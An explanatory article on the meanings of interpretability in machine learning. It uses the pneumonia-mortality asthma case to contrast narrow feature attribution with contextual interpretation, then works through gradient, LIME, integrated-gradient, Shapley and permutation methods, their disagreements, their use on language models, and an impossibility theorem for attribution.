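# Meanings of interpretability in machine learning: feature attribution compared with interpreting models in context

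## Two things people mean by interpreting a model

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a trained model. Researchers use the word in at least two senses. In the narrow sense, to interpret a model is to identify which input features drive an output. In the broader sense, it is to explain what the model's behaviour means given its training data, the question someone is asking and how people will use the model. Feature attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in an output, directly provide the narrow kind of interpretation. Whether they also provide the broader kind is much less clear. A hospital study from the 1990s is the standard illustration of the difference between the two.

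### Learning a function from examples

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns a prediction rule from past cases with known outcomes. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, started from the records of 14,199 adults hospitalized with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record has 46 features, which are measured parts of the input, such as the patient's age, blood pressure or history of asthma. The target is the real-world quantity the model should predict, here whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% of the patients did.

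The algorithm searches for a function that takes the features and returns a good guess at the target. Logistic regression, an old and simple method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training finds the weights $\beta$ that best fit the recorded outcomes. The finished function is the model. Its output is a number, such as a 9% chance of death, whereas the target is whether the patient dies.

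A flexible enough function can overfit, coming close to memorising its training data, so its success on those data is a poor guide to how it will do on others. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes how this happens in a neural network with too few training cases. The network's outputs move towards 0 and 1 for patients in the training set, and it then does badly on new ones. The usual safeguard is to hold some cases back for testing. In the 1997 study, the researchers trained on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested on the other 4,352.

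Error on the test set estimates how well the model will do on future patients if they resemble the patients in the data and receive the same care. Deployment (using the model in real decisions) can easily break that condition. For example, the pneumonia researchers wanted to help doctors decide which patients could safely stay at home, but every patient in their data had been in a hospital.

### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

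Some models are simple enough to read. One method in the pneumonia project produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples. A patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is classed as low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is classed as high risk. A doctor can check each rule against existing medical knowledge.

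The project's neural network had 63 inputs (the 46 features, 17 of them in two versions), eight intermediate units and roughly 600 weights, none of which corresponds to a medical statement by itself. Cooper and colleagues counted this as a weakness in 1997, because it is hard to see what such a network has learned or to add medical expertise that the data lack. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and explain it after training, using a second procedure that probes the model and returns something a person can understand, such as a score for each feature or a list of similar past cases. The explanation is then separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

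Readability is also a matter of degree. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, and a weighted vote settled conflicts among them. Anyone can read one of those rules, but hardly anyone could work out just by reading them what 200 rules jointly imply for a given patient.

### The asthma rule

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one pneumonia dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199-patient dataset, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

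*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that decision. The rule-learning system had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The rule contradicts medical sense, but it reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 features records treatment, so the algorithm attributed the lower risk to asthma.

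A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions would send asthmatic patients home, depriving them of the intensive care that had led to their low scores. Test error does not reveal this problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma rule should slightly improve predictions on the test set.

The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients or by dropping the asthma feature. They were more worried about other misleading patterns the networks might contain. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women. If they also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. The logistic regression model had the asthma flaw as well, but a person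 could find the weight for asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve and allows some terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees). These differences are small, but the readable model lost no accuracy on this problem. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which nobody had flagged in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two patterns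 as well, and say that this needs checking.

The 1995 and 1997 reports list asthma as a variable but do not mention the rule, and the 2015 paper does not give the number of asthmatic patients in intensive care. The causal explanation of the asthma rule therefore rests on its medical plausibility and on the word of people close to the original study (Caruana was one of its researchers). That seems enough for how people use the case, since the danger exists whenever a group identified in the data gets extra care that the data don't record.

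### What the asthma score leaves open

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all the terms for one patient apart from asthma add up to −2.0, which corresponds to an 11.9% chance of death, and that the asthma term is −0.3. The total becomes −2.3 and the predicted chance falls to 9.1%. "Asthma lowered this patient's score" is a correct answer in the narrow sense, and a better attribution method would not improve on it, because the score is a sum and asthma's share is one of the numbers in it.

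The answer does not include why the data have that pattern. In the slides of a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) adds a cause besides intensive care, which is that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. Either cause would produce a negative asthma term. But if the advantage comes from seeking help early, some of it might remain when patients are treated at home, whereas an advantage that comes from intensive care would be lost. Nothing in the model distinguishes the two causes, so someone would have to look at treatment records or ask the clinicians.

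How a hospital records its data also affects what a model's scores mean. In the pneumonia database, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0 because the people who built it coded both normal and missing values as 0. A score for "heart rate = 0" therefore applies to patients whose heart rate was normal or missing.

It also matters whether the person asking wants to know about the model or about asthma. The sentence about the lowered score is the finding for someone checking the model, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants to know what asthma does to people with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk than others if they stay out of hospital. They warn that their model, however readable, rests on correlation, and that some of its graphs would change if someone added or removed features and retrained it.

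The researchers also knew in general terms that the model might not suit triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model built from these data had in reality learned to separate low from higher risk of *inpatient* death. The 1997 study had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, an assumption that fails for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test it, but Cooper and colleagues rejected such a trial as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

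Better data helped only partly. The 2005 study followed 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. Its best model would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Of those, 132 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how these patients would have fared at home.

Caruana calls the same model good for health insurers but says it needs fixing before hospitals use it for admissions. He does not give the reason in the slides, but presumably an insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they will actually get, and asthmatic patients who get that care do have a low risk. The function, the attributions and the test error are the same for both users, who differ only in what they use the model for.

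Researchers still build models of this family. Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, tested one that identifies low-risk patients among those already in hospital with pneumonia. Inpatient records suit that question much better than the question of whom to admit. The old problem could return if a ward cut its monitoring of patients with low scores and that monitoring had helped keep similar patients safe.

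### Lipton's analysis of the word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers want different things from an interpretable model: grounds for trust, clues about causes, confidence that the model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. Lipton argues that these aims all reflect a mismatch between success on a test set and the real consequences of deployment. The asthma model is one of the examples. A hospital that used it for triage would treat asthmatic patients less aggressively, and that change in treatment would make the model's predictions wrong.

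Lipton concludes that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning and groups the distinct ideas it covers into transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. It can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), that every input and parameter has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that the training procedure itself is well understood, for example because it provably arrives at a single solution (algorithmic transparency). By these standards, the pneumonia rule sets were decomposable but barely simulatable. Post-hoc interpretability covers explanations produced after training, such as verbal justifications, visualisations and comparable cases. Lipton warns that these explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially when people tune them to satisfy an audience.

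This division sorts interpretations by how a person arrives at them, whereas the narrow and broader senses differ in what an interpretation has to cover. The asthma rule came from a transparent model, yet it was an interpretation only in the narrow sense. Lipton gives a smaller example, a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Anyone can read that weight directly from the model, but understanding it also requires knowing what else the model's builders measured.

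## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs behind one output

Anyone can look up the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Neither a neural network with 600 weights nor a large collection of decision trees has such a term, so researchers use feature attribution methods to calculate scores from the model's behavior. Many of these methods exist, and they can give different scores for the same prediction without any being wrong.

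### A model, a baseline and an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define a feature attribution method as a function of three things:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\phi_j$ is the score for the $j$th of $p$ features. The baseline $\mu$, which $x$ is compared with, can be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a distribution of inputs, such as the whole training set. If the model has several outputs, each feature gets a score for each of them.

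The choice of baseline affects the scores even when a model only adds up its terms. In the invented pneumonia example, asthma lowered a patient's total by 0.3 compared with not having asthma. If the baseline is instead a population in which 10% of patients have asthma, an asthmatic patient gets a score of −0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.27 for having asthma, and every other patient gets +0.03 for not having it.

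These scores are local, meaning each applies to one prediction. A global score describes how much a feature affects the model's predictions across a whole dataset. People often calculate it by averaging the absolute values of many local scores. A feature with a high global score can still have no effect on a particular patient's prediction.

An attribution also differs from a causal effect in the world. It describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, not how a condition such as asthma affects patients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about the data-generating process, the real-world causes and chance events that produced the training data. Researchers rarely state those assumptions, and the data satisfy them even less often.

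People also confuse attention weights with attributions because the weights look like scores for words. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute these weights to determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. A large weight doesn't establish that the output depended on that word, because different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that a plain average of the weights gives good attributions for some models and not for others. Its method, AT2, learns how much to count each attention head (one of the many units that compute such weights).

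### Gradients and single removals

A small function is enough to compare the main methods. Let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 and the baseline output is 0. This happens to be twice the kinetic energy of an object with mass $x_1$ and speed $x_2$, which gives the scores a physical meaning.

The gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output in that feature's direction:

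$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The slopes are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, so the scores at (1, 1) are (1, 2), regardless of the baseline. Raising the speed by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the output, while raising the mass by 0.01 adds 0.01.

A slope can be misleading about larger changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens out. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the feature appears nearly irrelevant. Two common variants are gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over copies of the input with random noise added. SmoothGrad makes the scores less noisy, but it still measures slopes near the input.

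Single removal instead sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

An object has no kinetic energy if its mass or speed is zero. Removing either feature therefore takes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1). For image models, researchers call this method occlusion because they cover one patch of the picture at a time.

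### LIME's local linear fit

LIME removes many combinations of features and summarises the results with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, including one whose internals nobody can see. The procedure first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then generates random versions of the input with some pieces missing, runs the model on each version, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Finally it fits a linear function $g$ to the results:

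$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

In this formula, $z'_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $D$ is the distance from the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of pieces in the explanation small. The fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores.

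Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's scores showed that some of its predictions depended, oddly, on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Explaining this took a count in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

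For the kinetic-energy function there are only four versions: both features present, one missing, the other missing, or both missing. The output is 1 for the full version and 0 for the other three. The square has become invisible, because each feature is either fully on or fully off, so LIME must give mass and speed the same score. Suppose that $D^2$ counts the missing features, that the fit uses each version once and that $\Omega$ is zero. If a version with one feature missing has weight $a$ relative to the original, both scores come out as

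$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{1}{1+a}, \qquad a = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$$

As the neighbourhood narrows from very wide to very narrow, $a$ falls from near 1 to near 0, and the scores move from near 1/2 towards the single-removal answer of (1, 1). The scores therefore depend partly on the user's choice of $\sigma$, which the model does not determine.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with the flattening problem by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. For a single baseline input $x'$, the score is

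$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from baseline to input. In the example it passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the slopes are $\alpha^2$ for mass and $2\alpha^2$ for speed. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}$$

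The scores add up to 1, the full difference between the two outputs. This is always true for a differentiable model, because the change in the output over each tiny step along the line is the sum of every feature's slope times its own small movement, and adding up the steps gives the total change. For Sarpong and Commey's flattening function, the method correctly gives 0.993. In practice, software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps.

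### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their real values and the rest come from the baseline. The score for feature $i$ is the average amount it adds when features switch on one at a time, over every possible order:

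$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The example has two orders. If mass comes first, it adds nothing because the speed is still zero, and speed then adds 1. If speed comes first, it adds nothing, and mass then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

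*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on this idea. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction. When features are correlated, different ways of filling in the absent features give different scores.

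Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a fixed amount and add the amounts up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The total must match the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must never fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. This is a good argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing an output, but the proof applies only once $v$ has been chosen, and choosing it requires deciding what the absence of a feature means.

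They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses different weights. In the example, the new weights force the fit to be exact for the full version and the empty one, so the scores must add up to 1. The two versions with one feature missing count equally in the fit, so each feature scores 1/2. This method, Kernel SHAP, is useful because it can work from a sample of feature combinations. An exact calculation needs the output for every combination, about 70 trillion for the 46 pneumonia features. For collections of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

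### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases in a dataset, which breaks that feature's connection with everything else, and measures how much the model's error grows:

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{error}(f \text{ with feature } j \text{ shuffled}) - \text{error}(f)$$

The result depends on a dataset and its true outcomes, so the point (1, 1) alone isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose that $f$ predicts its target perfectly and that mass and speed vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. With squared error, the importance is then about 0.033 for mass and 0.059 for speed. If each is instead 0 or 1 with equal chance, the same function gives 0.25 for both.

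Shuffling the asthma column in the pneumonia data would probably increase the model's error slightly, but that increase would not show whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. A hospital would need to know the direction to notice that something was wrong.

### Completeness, linearity and four correct answers

Two properties help to sort the local methods. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output:

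$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. When $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, feature $j$ must get the same score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Other researchers use the word for a broader condition, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores.

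| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Sum | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Single removal | (1, 1) | 2 | No | Yes |
| LIME | From (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1) | 1 to 2 | Not in general | Yes, unless it leaves out features |
| Integrated gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, and SHAP in its usual form | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree when the model is additive and there is a single baseline input. Each gives feature $j$ the difference between $f_j$ at the input and $f_j$ at the baseline. The three methods can disagree only when features interact, as mass and speed do.

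Each pair of numbers for the kinetic-energy function is a correct answer to some question:

- (1, 2) is how fast the output rises for a small increase in each feature. An engineer who could improve one of them slightly would want this pair.
- (1, 1) is how much of the output would disappear if one feature alone went to zero. It shows that neither is dispensable.
- (1/3, 2/3) is how the total increase divides between the features if both grow from zero together at the same rate.
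- (1/2, 1/2) is how the increase divides if each feature jumps from zero to its full value in turn, averaged over the two orders.

The question "Which feature matters more?" has no answer until the person asking picks one of these methods. Speed scores higher under the gradient and integrated gradients, while the other two methods give a tie. The choice between the last two pairs of scores is especially arbitrary, since $f$ contains no information about whether its inputs increased together or were added one at a time.

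Changing the baseline also changes what the scores measure. With a baseline of (1, 0), an object that has mass but is at rest, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give (0, 1), because the mass is the same in the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$. They argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other choices behind their scores.

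### The disagreement problem

People often compute several kinds of scores and expect them to agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw scores differed.

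The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both explanations. They then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of images.

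One of the tabular datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. On a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on the news articles, where fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position in both rankings for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. The difference between patches and pixels may explain part of that gap, but the methods also differed.

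Much of this fits the view that the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and both measure slopes. Gradient times input, a crude one-step version of integrated gradients from a zero baseline, agreed well with integrated gradients. The gradient and integrated gradients measure different things, and they agreed much less.

How people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers five pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The team had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't measure how common disagreement is. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time it was. In about a third of cases, they chose an explanation because it matched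 their intuition better. Choosing by intuition would be a bad way to find problems like the asthma pattern, because the explanation that reveals such a problem is the one that looks wrong.

Fourteen participants said they had run into disagreements in their own work. Half of them settled the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or the quality of its documentation, and another 36% had no clear way to do so. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, reviewed about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing models and found that researchers outside that field favour SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use.

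*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found the same kind of disagreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Some of the variation is random noise, since Kernel SHAP and LIME both rely on samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on each case with the model fixed. The leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs on two datasets, but in only 70% on a consumer credit dataset with ordinary random sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than dividing a continuous feature into bins did. Retraining the model adds further variation.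 Across 50 retrained models in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP's order for pairs of nearly identical features flipped in 28% to 48% of cases.

Noise is the easier problem, because more samples reduce it. No amount of sampling would make the gradient agree with Shapley values on $x_1x_2^2$.

### When the output is a text

A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its response one token at a time. To apply feature attribution to it, someone has to decide which pieces of the prompt count as features, what it means for a piece to be absent, and which number represents the output. These decisions are easier when the input is a table of patient data.

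The number is the biggest change. All the formulas above need one, and a paragraph isn't a number. A common solution is to hold the response fixed and use the log-probability that the model assigns to it:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the response. If a model gives a certain year a probability of 0.8 with a passage in the prompt and 0.1 without it, the passage's single-removal score for that token is log 0.8 − log 0.1, or about 2.1. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests several attribution methods on six language models, using a prompt and a fixed response. One method, ReAgent, replaces each token with plausible alternatives instead of deleting it.

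*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies single removal to whole papers. A language model writes a research idea after reading a set of retrieved papers. The researchers then remove one paper at a time and measure how the probability of the same text changes, with separate scores for the motivation, core idea, approach and validation. They keep the earlier tokens of the idea in place when scoring later ones, which may hide some influence. If a paper supplied a key term in the first sentence, the model can later copy the term from its own text, so removing the paper will make little difference there.

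A fixed response also ties the scores to exact wording, even though a model could give the same answer in other words. The tool presented in *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating new responses. It collects ten for each altered prompt, checks each against a yes-or-no test, such as whether it contains "no", and uses the share that pass as the output for Kernel SHAP. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right part of the text. When the user split the sentences into phrases, the scores showed that "signature and only dish" also affected the answer, and a measure of how well the scores match the model's behaviour rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

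The number can also be a judgement of quality. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer. In the paper's full Shapley calculation, a language model rates how well each subset of the sources answers the question, from 0 to 1. MaxShapley instead breaks the answer into key points, and the language model rates how relevant each source is to each point.

Retrieved sources often repeat each other, which makes the choice of method important. Suppose two web pages both give the year a bridge opened, and either one is enough for a correct answer. Removing one page changes nothing, so single removal scores both pages 0 and makes them look useless. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each. The single-removal scores add up to too little here, whereas they added up to too much in the kinetic-energy example, where both features were necessary.

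*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. They can be computed for any function that assigns a number to each set of inputs. But the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer log-probability, a yes-or-no test or a quality rating as that number, and each can produce different scores for the same prompt.

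The size of the input and output pieces also matters. *LAQuer* (2025) lets a reader select any part of a response and traces it to specific parts of the sources. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on single items such as numbers, years and names. AT2 can also score a model's intermediate reasoning, treating that text as an input to the final answer.

Scoring larger pieces of the prompt can be more informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one language model predict another's answer to a new question about a passage, with and without an explanation of the other model's answer to an earlier question. Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the highest-scoring word changed it by about one point at most, and slightly lowered it for two of the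 three models. The models' own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points. Part of that gain probably came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers.

A missing word is hard to represent because language has no natural zero, and deleting the word can leave a broken sentence. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes integrated gradients baselines made of mask or padding tokens, which are special symbols that stand for a hidden word or an empty space. The straight line from such a baseline to a real word passes through points that don't correspond to any word, so the method measures slopes at inputs unlike anything in the training data.

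One response is to train the model to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which learned by filling in randomly hidden tokens, so a prompt with a hidden word resembles its training data. This makes its output for an incomplete prompt more trustworthy, though a person might want to compare a word with something other than a blank. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

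"Attribution" has a second meaning in work on language models. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), evaluating attribution means checking whether external evidence supports the claims in a text. This is separate from whether a source influenced the text. A retrieved page may support a sentence without having influenced it, because the model had already learned the fact in training. A model may also misread a page and write something false, in which case the page has a high influence score for a claim it contradicts.

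## Whether attribution scores tell how a model would respond to a changed input

The kinetic-energy scores differed because each pair was the answer to a different question. There is only one right answer to whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature of an input changed a little and the others didn't, and anyone able to run the model on the changed input can find it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the model, scores from integrated gradients or SHAP are not guaranteed to predict this answer better than a random guess. This is so even though the question should be easy for feature attribution, since answering it takes no knowledge of where the training data came from or what the model is for.

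### A hypothesis test on one feature

A user wants to know how the output of a model $f$ behaves as feature $j$ of an input $x$ moves between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$, for some distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two possibilities. In one version, the null hypothesis is that the output is constant over this range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. Another version tests whether the output increases or decreases with the feature, which matters to someone hoping for a different decision.

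The user sees only the attribution scores $\Phi(f)$. A test is any rule $h$ that turns those scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For instance, the rule might be to reject whenever the feature's score is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \,\in\, \text{null}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \,\in\, \text{alternative}} h(\Phi(f))$$

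Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Each is the lowest such chance across all the models the user might be facing. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever the rate of random rejection.

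The theorem applies to any complete and linear attribution method, and it makes two further assumptions. The baseline must put some probability on values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, meet this condition easily. The conclusion is that every test satisfies

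$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

To see why, suppose that a flat model and a varying model receive identical scores. The rule $h$ then rejects with the same probability $r$ for both. Its specificity is at most $1 - r$ because of the flat model, and its sensitivity is at most $r$ because of the varying one. The same argument applies to any other rule that uses only the scores. To complete the proof, we need to find such a pair of models.

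### Three models with the same score

Suppose that the output depends only on feature 1, so that $f(x) = g(x_1)$. Linearity allows $g$ to be treated as the whole model, and completeness then gives its only input the entire difference from the baseline average:

$$\phi_1 = g(x_1) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[g(X_1)]$$

The two conditions fully determine the score, so integrated gradients and Shapley values must agree here. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more broadly that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

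Let the baseline be uniform on [−1, 1] and let $x_1 = 0$. The functions $g(x) = x$, $g(x) = 0$ and $g(x) = -x$ all equal 0 at this point and average 0 over the baseline. Feature 1 therefore scores zero in all three cases, although increasing it raises the output in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third.

There is nothing special about a score of zero. Suppose that the user asks about changes of up to 0.1, and add to each of the three functions the term

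$$k \cdot \max(0,\ |x| - 0.1)$$

This term is zero throughout the range from −0.1 to 0.1, so it doesn't affect the right answer, but it changes the average over the baseline by $0.405k$, making the score $-0.405k$. The rising, flat and falling functions all score −0.81 when $k = 2$ and +0.81 when $k = -2$. With a suitable $k$, any of the three behaviours can have any score. These functions are simple enough that a network with four ReLU units can represent each of them exactly.

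Near this input, the model does use the feature whose score is close to zero, and small changes to the feature with the large score matter little. A user could reasonably infer the opposite from the scores. The score of −0.81 correctly describes how the output at $x_1 = 0$ compares with its average over the baseline, which is 0.81 higher. But that average covers values from −1 to 1, and the user asked only about −0.1 to 0.1.

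The same counterexample applies to single removal, even though that method isn't complete in general. When only one feature affects the output, replacing it with baseline values and averaging the resulting drop gives the same formula for $\phi_1$.

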